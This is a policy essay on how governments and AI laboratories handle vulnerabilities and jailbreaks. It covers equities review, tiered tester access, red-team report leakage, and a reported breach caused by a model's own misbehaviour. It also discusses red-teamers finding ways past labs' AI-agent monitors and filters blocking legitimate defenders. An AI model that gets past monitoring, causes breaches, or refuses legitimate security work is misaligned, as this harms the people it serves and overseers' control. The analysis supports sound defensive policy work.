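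Britain gives the final say in most cases to its head of cyber defence, who works for the intelligence agency, while the United States gives it to a committee of departments, several of which do no spying. The American arrangement brings in more outside interests, but the British one may be better at turning defensive expertise into a decision, because officials don't have to explain the flaw to departments such as the Treasury within five days.

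Britain also has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees how the intelligence agencies use their powers. In November 2018, GCHQ invited IPCO to oversee the equities process, and its inspectors watched a board meeting the following year. The American charter relies instead on annual reports, which the NSA's secretariat prepares. Inspectors can see the cases behind a report, though they depend on GCHQ to bring every flaw into the process.

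Britain reviews each decision within 12 months, about as often as the United States. It doesn't normally reconsider flaws that an ally has already assessed and shared. Since the American process also has an exemption for partner agreements, a flaw that one country shares with the other may be seriously reviewed only by the country that found it.

### Disclosure figures

The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The remaining 9% included flaws it had kept and flaws the maker had fixed first. The figure doesn't show how many flaws there were, how serious they were or when the NSA disclosed them. Reuters reported that year, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. Even an agency that eventually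 disclosed every flaw could have exploited each one for years first.

In its first public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies across the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023. Ten of these had come up for review in earlier years. The yearly reconsideration therefore leads to some disclosures, but the government had probably been holding those ten flaws for some time.

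Congress requires the public part of the report to give the number of flaws disclosed but not the number kept, so readers can't calculate the disclosure rate. If the 91% rate still held, the 39 disclosures would mean the government kept about 4 of 43 flaws. But the published count would also be 39 if the government had kept 400 flaws, a disclosure rate of about 9%.

Outside estimates suggest a small stockpile, at least before AI could find flaws in bulk. In a talk covered by Fortune (2016), Jason Healey of Columbia University argued that the NSA was holding dozens of flaws. Most of his audience of hackers had guessed hundreds, and some had guessed thousands. He worked from public evidence, so his estimate isn't conclusive, and it is now ten years old.

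Britain's figures are even vaguer. In its 2018 report, IPCO wrote only that GCHQ discloses many flaws but not all. Even a confirmed disclosure can be hard to interpret. When GCHQ reported a flaw to Microsoft, Lawfare noted that the agency might have disclosed it straight after finding it, used it until an opponent obtained it, or caught someone else using it. Only the first possibility would suggest that the process strongly favours defence.

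If the government published the number of flaws it kept, even a year or two late, outsiders could check the disclosure rate. An adversary would learn little from a total that names no products. The total would need to include the exempt flaws, or agencies could raise the rate by moving flaws into the exempt categories.

### Whether the rules cover jailbreaks and AI-found flaws

The American charter predates ChatGPT by five years, and its definitions fit ordinary software much better than AI models. The charter covers weaknesses in information systems that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A prompt that makes a model leak a customer's files would probably qualify, but one that makes it explain how to build a weapon may not, because the model's owner loses no data and the service keeps running.

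A lawyer could call that jailbreak a weakness in the model's internal controls, which would bring it within the definition. But the charter also excludes the misuse of available features to make a device operate in a non-standard way, and typing an unusual request into a chatbot closely resembles that. Evidence that a model can carry out a cyberattack fits the definition even less well, since there may be no flaw to report.

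Even if the charter covers jailbreaks, it would exclude most of those that reach the government, because it treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it. When Anthropic tells federal officials about a jailbreak of its own model, the board has nothing to decide. An agency could still use the prompt until Anthropic blocks it, and perhaps for longer against a competitor's model with the same weakness. Government testers have a stronger reason to submit a jailbreak to the board if they find it before the developer does, and the testers at CAISI belong to the Commerce Department, which has a seat on the board.

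For ordinary software flaws, whether the process applies depends largely on who runs the model. If an NSA team runs a private company's model and finds a zero-day, the government has found the flaw and must submit it. If the company finds it and tells the software's maker, as happened with PHP, the process doesn't apply. If the company tells only the government, the charter's opening paragraph is ambiguous. The process begins when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, but the stated priority is to disclose flaws that the government itself discovers.

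The ambiguity matters more now that the US government has a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) reports that the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was set up under Executive Order 14409 and has managers from the Treasury and CISA. A simple rule that every flaw a company submits for repair goes to the maker, and that no agency may ask the board to keep it, would remove the doubt.

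Britain already has part of this rule. The NCSC promises to exempt any flaw outsiders report from the equities process and to disclose it, as Townsend explains in SecurityWeek, so a security researcher can report to this branch of GCHQ without giving GCHQ the option of keeping the flaw secret. The promise is less useful to an AI developer reporting a jailbreak of its own model, because the developer already knows about the flaw and needs GCHQ to promise not to use it before it is fixed.

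### The flood of AI-found flaws

Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change its process for keeping flaws for offensive operations, because AI is about to produce a flood of them. Both have worked on cyber policy in the White House, and Michael Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Other evidence from 2026 suggests that they are right about the pressure on the process.

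The volume alone could overwhelm a board that meets monthly. Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. The board should never see most of these, because the finders can report them directly. But if agencies using similar models found just 1% as many and wanted to keep them, the board would face 1,290 cases in four months, or more than 320 at each meeting. Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of submissions and will use AI to sort them, but the 2017 charter made no such provision.

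The deadlines are also too long. If each step takes the full time allowed, a disputed flaw spends 13 business days in notices and discussions, up to a month waiting for the board and another 7 business days on its way to the maker, or roughly two months in total. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic cut the time it gives makers to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in November 2026, partly because other people are increasingly finding the same ones. At that pace, a flaw could become public while the board is still discussing it, and a yearly review of the flaws it has kept is too slow.

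In *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, Che describes a shift from scarce zero-days, which governments hoarded, to plentiful ones that an educated AI user can find. Keeping a flaw secret now helps an attacker less, because they can probably find another, and puts everyone else at greater risk, because a criminal may soon find the same one.

Slow patching is the best argument against disclosure. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Healey cites an average of 243 days for organisations to patch a flaw, while the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. Disclosure can therefore expose many users to attack before they patch. But if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, keeping it secret leaves even careful users without a patch. The argument for secrecy holds only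 for flaws that others would probably miss, and AI is making those harder to identify.

The pressure to keep flaws secret could return later. Joyce has compared the coming years to a cleansing forest fire that destroys old, weak software, and Healey expects the software that replaces it to have far fewer flaws. Each remaining flaw would then be rare and valuable to a spy, so any reform that relies on zero-days staying cheap might fail.

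One possible reform is to make disclosure automatic. An agency would have, say, ten days to persuade the board to keep a flaw secret, and permission would expire after 60 days unless the board renewed it. A backlog, which prolongs secrecy under the current charter, would then lead to more disclosure. A paper presented in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a broader effort, coordinated nationally and internationally, that includes software makers and critical infrastructure operators. This would help with repairs but also reveal unfixed flaws to many more people.

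### The attackers' influence over the process

Critics object that the attacking side runs the process. In the United States, the NSA provides the secretariat, which sends out the notices and keeps the records. In Britain, the decision-makers seem to come almost entirely from the intelligence community, according to *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies. The group wanted a wider range of people involved and pointed out that GCHQ had not named the other departments that may join the board.

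Joyce's career shows how one person can move between these roles. He led the NSA's hackers in Tailored Access Operations before he directed the equities process from the White House. He later returned to the NSA and ran its Cybersecurity Directorate. Supporters of the combined model could cite him as an exceptionally well-informed judge, though critics could object that he had unusually close ties to the attackers.

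In principle, the NSA can lose a vote. Of the board's ten members, only Defense, Justice, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have an obvious use for a large supply of exploits. The other six could outvote them, although Homeland Security may side with the investigators because its Secret Service investigates cybercrime.

The NSA has more influence before anyone votes. Its staff decide whether a flaw meets the threshold for submission, write the description and know the most about what the flaw can do. An official at the Commerce Department then has five business days to object, probably without having seen the exploit work. The NSA's expertise, which supporters cite as a reason for combining the two jobs, also makes it hard to contradict. The board would be a better check if CISA, or another body with no attacking mission, tested the flaw itself and wrote a second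 assessment.

Levy replied to critics that separation would leave defenders with less influence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the NCSC were outside GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws. The NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them, so Britain would probably be less secure.

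He is right that moving the defenders out would not stop the attackers' research. But his argument shows only that defenders need to see the flaws and have a say, and a government can guarantee both by law without making them work for the intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, for example, has a seat on the American board without being part of the NSA. A separate NCSC could have the same right, and even a veto, though it would still depend on GCHQ to submit the flaws that GCHQ finds.

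His reply also applies only to flaws that spies find themselves. AI developers, security firms and independent researchers can choose whom to tell, and they may tell nobody in government if they expect an agency to use what they report. The NCSC addresses that fear by promising to disclose outsiders' reports, which takes those reports out of the weighing process.

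## The case for controlling access instead of dividing organisations

AI laboratories mostly act on a third view, that a tester's employer matters less than what the tester can open, keep and pass on. Following the security principle of least privilege, a laboratory chooses people it trusts, gives each only the access the job needs and withdraws it when the job ends. Laboratories can do this without waiting for governments to reorganise their agencies, and they can use good testers wherever they work.

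The hard part of controlling access is deciding how much a job needs, because testers with too little will miss dangers and testers with a lot could do more damage.

### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. Some assessments run for more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

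These parts combine into three levels:

- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends prompts, reads the answers and gets only basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and gets more detail about its training and safeguards.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and gets comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it.

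The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the levels are an attempt to do so. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model whose abilities have jumped suddenly. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also reveals more about the model. For example, an evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and design from the word probabilities available at AL2.

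The levels measure how far a tester can see into a model, not how much harm the tester could do with it. Charnock and colleagues class querying a "helpful-only" model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, as black-box access, the lowest level. They also warn that a malicious evaluator could ask such a model for help with a cyberattack. A tester at the lowest level may therefore be able to do more harm than one who can read every weight of a weak model.

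### RUSI's framework for outside testers

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published the most detailed attempt to match access with safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops that RUSI ran between October and December 2025, and on separate consultations. Together these involved 39 experts, including evaluators, red-teamers, security specialists and laboratory staff. Google supported the project. The framework covers only closed models and excludes testing by government regulators and law enforcement.

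Hurel and colleagues adopt the three access levels and identify seven security risks. Model theft is copying the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction is learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model. Model manipulation is altering the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger during retraining, whereas a jailbreak or other safety bypass gets round the model's safeguards without changing it. Accidental exposure is the unintended leak of sensitive material. Credential compromise is the theft of a tester's login details, and access persistence is access that stays open after the job has ended. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

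One controlled release has already failed because of accidental exposure. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate these risks for each of eight kinds of access, from sending prompts to working with the computers that run the model. A rating is high if the access is a main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and sending prompts and reading evaluation results as the safest overall, though both carry some risk. The ratings draw on research, public incidents and expert opinion, but they call them indicative because few incidents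 involving outside testers are public.

They then propose controls of three types. The table gives examples for weaponisation and for six of the seven risks.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Sealed environments that block exports | Session logs; staff screening | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed test | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting answers to copy the model |
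| Jailbreak | Isolated environment for retraining | Coordinated disclosure; time-limited testing | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers by clearance or scope | Vetting of testers | Duty to tell the developer of dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Training; rules for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
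| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys; least privilege | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Regular checks; departure checklists | End dates for access |

Developers are responsible for every technical control. They share responsibility with evaluators for the contractual controls and for all procedural controls except those against capability reconstruction, which developers handle alone. Evaluators are never solely responsible for a control, which is odd because only they can supervise how their staff store notes and transcripts in their own offices. The list of controls also has no separate entry for model manipulation, the obvious danger of letting testers alter a model.

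The duty to report dual-use capabilities within hours resembles China's 48-hour rule for software flaws, except that the report goes to the company that can fix the problem rather than to the state.

Each control has a gap. A sealed environment stops a tester from copying the weights but not from memorising a prompt that worked. Logs deter misuse and help investigators afterwards, but a red-teamer's normal work looks like an attack, so logged attacks are weak evidence of misuse. Vetting screens out people with a known problem but misses those who decide to misuse their access later. A hardware key, a small device needed to log in, stops a thief who has only the password but not a tester who misuses their own key. An expiry date closes a tester's account, but the tester still has their notes. Contracts let a developer sue if it can show who leaked, but they don't bind someone who buys a stolen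 jailbreak.

Limiting what each credential can access helps when one is stolen. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which are codes that let software use a model. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What a leaked red-team report gives an attacker

Red-team reports fall under "evaluation data and results" in RUSI's matrix. Hurel and colleagues rate that row as follows.

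| Risk | Rating | What the data could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Not applicable | |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | What the model can do and where its development is heading |
| Model manipulation | Low | The same information |
| Jailbreak | Medium | Known weaknesses and defences |
| Weaponisation | Low | Threat models that help an attacker choose targets |
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and test methods |
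| Credential compromise | Medium | Logins for the testing systems |
| Access persistence | Not applicable | |

Suppose a red team tried 400 prompts on a chatbot and six got past its safeguards. An attacker who tried the same 400 in random order would need about 57 tries on average to reach the first success (401 ÷ 7), and each failure would give the developer a chance to notice and close the account. An attacker with the red team's leaked report would need only one try, so the developer would have no failed attempts to notice.

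The developer can block the six prompts, but the rest of the report is still of some use to an attacker, who could avoid repeating the 394 failed attempts and use the description of the safeguards to decide where to look next. If the report also names the testing server and someone has carelessly included a login, the attacker may be able to read the next report as well.

The low rating for weaponisation is reasonable for a table of test scores, but it looks too low for a report containing a working exploit, which an attacker could use without using the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company used one of its security models to find over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, any of which could help an intruder gain greater control of a machine. A report listing those flaws would be far more dangerous than one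 that scored the model's ability to find them. The matrix would be more useful if it rated scores, working prompts and software exploits separately, because a tester's manager may need the scores but doesn't need the prompts or exploits.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic controls access to a whole model in Project Glasswing, which is meant to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected firms because it feared that a general release would lead to more large cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed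 that the software industry needed time to prepare.

The partners used that time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Claude model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after each met its security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and that other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

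Vetting works much less well with 100,000 organisations than with 200. Suppose that each of 200 organisations has an independent 0.1% chance per year of misusing its access or letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To keep the risk at 18% with 100,000 organisations, each one's chance of failure would have to be about 500 times lower. The first few hundred organisations to get access are probably among the most careful, yet people have still used Mythos without permission through a contractor.

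One answer is to offer weaker versions more widely. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. It describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. An outsider who jailbreaks the public version therefore gets some of what the vetted users have.

Another way to control access is to give people the model's results without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. A customer of a security product built on Mythos might receive only a suggested patch and have no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic's own scanning product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes.

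This stops a user from giving the model a different task, but the user still receives its findings, and a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns. That limit depends heavily on how well Anthropic can check ownership, since anyone can copy an open-source project into a private folder and ask for a scan.

By late November vetted organisations could apply for the newest version through two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. Some vetted security customers had an earlier agreement that Anthropic would retain none of their data, and they may keep that agreement until a new system can run the misuse checks on customers' own storage. If one of them misused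 the model before then, Anthropic would probably have little data to investigate.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme divides security users by the work they do. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who review code, analyse malicious software and respond to break-ins. It removes the filters that screen security requests to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red is for people who write exploits or simulate attacks with permission, and it adds models OpenAI has trained for that work.

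OpenAI tested the models with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can reach, completed 95.0%. Blue users gain almost nothing on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to refuse them even without the filters. Someone who stole a Blue account would therefore get much less help with an attack than someone who stole a Red one.

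The conditions have become more detailed since August. OpenAI now offers Red only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions, and requires further approval for its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply for Blue if they verify their identity and use a hardware key. Approval alone doesn't lift any safeguards. An organisation must switch on access for chosen staff or projects, and may not resell it or pass it to customers. These rules reduce the number of people who can reach a dangerous model by accident, but they don't stop an approved employee from taking an exploit out of the organisation.

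OpenAI also warns that a model with fewer safeguards could cause harm through its own misbehaviour. Vetting the human user does not prevent this, as an OpenAI test demonstrated when it led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI advises customers to run these models in isolated environments without access to the open internet, specify which systems the models may touch and review risky actions before they take effect. For AI agents that do red-teaming, these limits take the place of the contracts and penalties that restrain people.

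### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside assessors work under different terms, with more information and tighter limits on what they can publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

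OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Red-teamers with close access find weaknesses that outsiders would probably miss. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Until these are fixed, the people who did this work know ways to get an AI agent past the monitoring at two leading laboratories.

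Because METR works with both companies, it could also unintentionally carry one company's knowledge to the other, a problem that Charnock and colleagues describe. Redaction can't prevent this, because the evaluator has already seen what is withheld from the public. A rule like Brewer and Nash's could, if METR assigned different people to each company and kept their files apart, which would require enough qualified staff.

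Bounty hunters usually get less access than embedded assessors and face stricter confidentiality rules. The confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise keep honest researchers from publishing too early, but a dishonest researcher could still sell the jailbreak. A selected group can also miss things. Townsend reports that an outside bounty programme of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's classifiers before Fable 5 was released. Amazon's researchers reported a narrower jailbreak within days of the release.

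### What a tester remembers

Repairing a weakness can make a tester's knowledge of it obsolete, although the developer cannot take that knowledge back. In the first section's example, a finding with 20 holders carried a yearly risk of misuse or loss of about 18%, and halving the number of holders reduced this to just under 10%. If the developer instead repairs the weakness within 30 days, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the risk with all 20 holders falls to about 1.6%. Doing both reduces it to about 0.8%.

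Fixing a flaw quickly therefore matters more than limiting who can read about it, at least when a fix is possible. Quick fixes work best for jailbreaks of models that run on the developer's own servers, where nobody has to wait for users to install a patch.

Access controls do much less to prevent official reuse, because most are designed to catch people who break the rules. OpenAI's terms forbid Daybreak users to test systems without authorisation, which on paper would exclude most espionage. But the terms govern only the use of the model, so they don't stop an agency from exploiting a flaw it learned about in permitted defensive work. This is a practical concern, since the NSA has used Mythos. RUSI's framework does not cover government regulators or police.

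### Redactions that hide findings

A developer has good reason to remove a working jailbreak from a public report. It has an equally strong reason to remove anything embarrassing, and readers can't tell from a redaction which it removed. They also can't tell whether a month's delay gives the developer time to fix a flaw or postpones bad news until after a product launch.

Anthropic published totals and a few examples from the early results of Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that the public had to take the company's word for the rest, and he found the small number of patches strange. Anthropic had already said that details would endanger users whose software was still unpatched, and promised to give far more once the patches were in wide use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) adds that the company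 wouldn't name the new partners either, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose them well.

A developer could partly answer this objection by immediately publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the full report is released, anyone can use it to check that the developer hasn't altered the report. A fingerprint with no matching report shows that a finding is still unpublished.

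For assessments, the usual reply is to let an independent party see what the public can't. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. For a later review, METR read five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed on the forum LessWrong what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that the redactions had changed neither the conclusions nor the tone.

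This works if the assessor can say publicly that a redaction went too far, but less well if companies decide in advance which facts can be published. METR wrote its public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* only after each developer had received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

A more serious test came in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its estimate and tell readers that the evidence was missing. Readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they couldn't check the reasoning themselves.

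Narrower powers to withhold findings would help. A developer might be allowed to withhold a working prompt or exploit until it has a fix, up to a set time limit, but not to withhold the fact that testers found a serious weakness. An attacker gains little from learning that a model failed a test, whereas a customer or regulator may need to know at once.

### Defenders locked out

Access controls also block people with legitimate requests, because filters act on the request, usually with little information about who sent it. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately conservative at launch, so the company expected to divert some legitimate security work away from the model. OpenAI admits that its standard filters can block real defensive work, and security researchers complained of persistent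 refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

While Hugging Face was responding to its breach, filters on restricted models kept its defenders from getting help because the filters couldn't distinguish them from attackers. Someone investigating a break-in may need to show a model the intruder's code and ask what it does or how to reproduce the attack, and an intruder might ask the same questions.

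Even an accurate filter will block mostly legitimate requests if attackers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 security requests come from attackers, a filter that stops 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones will block 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones. If identity checks produce a group in which only 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious, removing the filter for that group lets through about 500 more legitimate requests and at most 10 more malicious ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 10 could do, which is why OpenAI asks more of Red users than of Blue ones.

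Verification programmes are the laboratories' main response to the lockout problem, but they favour people who applied before they needed help. A company in the middle of a breach may have no hardware keys, no approved account and no time to wait for a decision that OpenAI says isn't automatic. Large firms can also push for access in ways that small ones can't. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

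A vetted security firm could fill some of the gap. OpenAI lets approved partners use Daybreak models in their products and managed services, so a company under attack can hire a partner without applying for access itself. That may be the quickest safe route, although the victim has to pay and another firm learns about the victim's weaknesses. A public incident-response team with standing access could do the same for hospitals and small businesses, provided it had no duty to share what it learned with an agency that attacks computers.

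## The case for sharing findings widely

Dividing organisations, reviewing each flaw in secret and vetting testers all limit how many people learn of a weakness. Supporters of wide sharing think these limits also do harm. They want more people to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and the results to reach everyone who could fix a weakness or guard against it. Wide sharing doesn't require publishing at once, since a finder can first give the maker time to prepare a fix.

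Much of the case for sharing findings widely depends on the claim that attackers will soon find the same weaknesses anyway. Two research teams tested this claim on ordinary software in 2017 and got very different rates of rediscovery. Both teams did their work before AI could find flaws in bulk.

### The dangers of a small circle

While a flaw stays secret from the software's maker, nobody can fix it, and users don't know to take precautions. This does no harm if no attacker knows about the flaw, but whoever keeps the secret can't check that. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. It went unnoticed for years, then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. Both reported it, but a criminal who found it that week would have had no reason to tell anyone.

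A small group of testers also misses weaknesses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers' own safety teams may be too small, and their members too alike, to anticipate how people around the world will use a model. It lists weaknesses that outsiders found after release. Some involved requests in languages with little training data, and others let users remove a model's safeguards by retraining it through the company's own service, without the company noticing.

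Secrecy also concentrates power. Someone who knows of an unfixed flaw in popular software can attack anyone who runs it, and the targets can't prepare. A developer that chooses its own outside testers can favour friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to join its programmes. Their evidence came from informal conversations among people who already did this research, so it can't show how common the problem was.

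Restrictions deter honest people most, because attackers ignore terms of service. A researcher who fears losing an account may test a mild prompt instead of a dangerous one, or share the results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues had seen both. As a result, the people who would report weaknesses may study the most serious ones least.

Finally, people can sell the flaws they keep secret. According to Herr and colleagues, malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the software's maker will. A patch destroys much of a flaw's market value, so a finder who is tempted to sell has less to gain if others are likely to report the same flaw soon.

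### A safe harbour for outside researchers

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that the terms of service of most leading AI companies prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator produced plagiarised images. They proposed that companies promise not to sue people for public-interest research or suspend their accounts for it.

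Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and waive claims under a copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. In return, researchers would report weaknesses promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid harming users and delete any private data they came across. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. The promise would not stop prosecutors from bringing criminal charges, for example over illegal images that a test produced.

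The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers and give them access. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys. A company unwilling to give up that much control could instead let anyone it suspends appeal to an independent reviewer.

Attackers might pose as researchers. The legal promise would do little for them, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, and someone who sold a jailbreak could not. The technical promise is riskier, because an impostor with a university's key could do harm before anyone investigated, and universities would have the same trouble with vetting that laboratories do.

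The proposal would increase the number of people who look for weaknesses much more than the number who read about unfixed ones, so it is compatible with strict control of the findings. An honest finder who reports early can also shorten the time a weakness goes unfixed.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for certain jailbreaks. Legislators have done less. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states, four of them now law. The bills don't punish researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for good-faith research.

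Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, expects that a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks will give developers one more reason to refuse any request that resembles an attack. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so an authorised test doesn't count. Even under that law, a developer may treat the test as misuse and close the tester's account.

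### Why ordinary disclosure fits jailbreaks badly

The 90-day convention comes from ordinary software, where one maker is usually responsible for a flaw and can write a patch for users to install. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the finder has to decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found no agreement among researchers on when to notify a company or whether to publish prompts. A deadline is also meant to give the maker time for a fix, which is doubtful for some jailbreaks and impossible for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

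Publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers sooner than publishing a software flaw does. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, found that developers needed a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit. AI has probably shortened that time, but a defender who reads about a flaw may still have some time to act. A jailbreak prompt needs no further development, so anyone can paste it into a chatbot on the day it appears.

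Publication deadlines put pressure on developers that is hard to replace. When Barton-Cooper sent xAI his universal jailbreak and got an automated reply, the prospect of publication was one of the few things that could have made the company act. A finder could keep most of that pressure while withholding the prompt if, at the deadline, they published what kind of harm the jailbreak permits and when the developer heard about it.

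### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart studied an anonymous supplier's private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended. Outsiders found and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the flaws in the collection per year, though the share varied a great deal from year to year. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

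The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict a long or short life, such as the type of flaw or the system it affected, and found none that were statistically significant. An agency deciding whether to disclose a flaw therefore can't easily tell whether it would stay secret.

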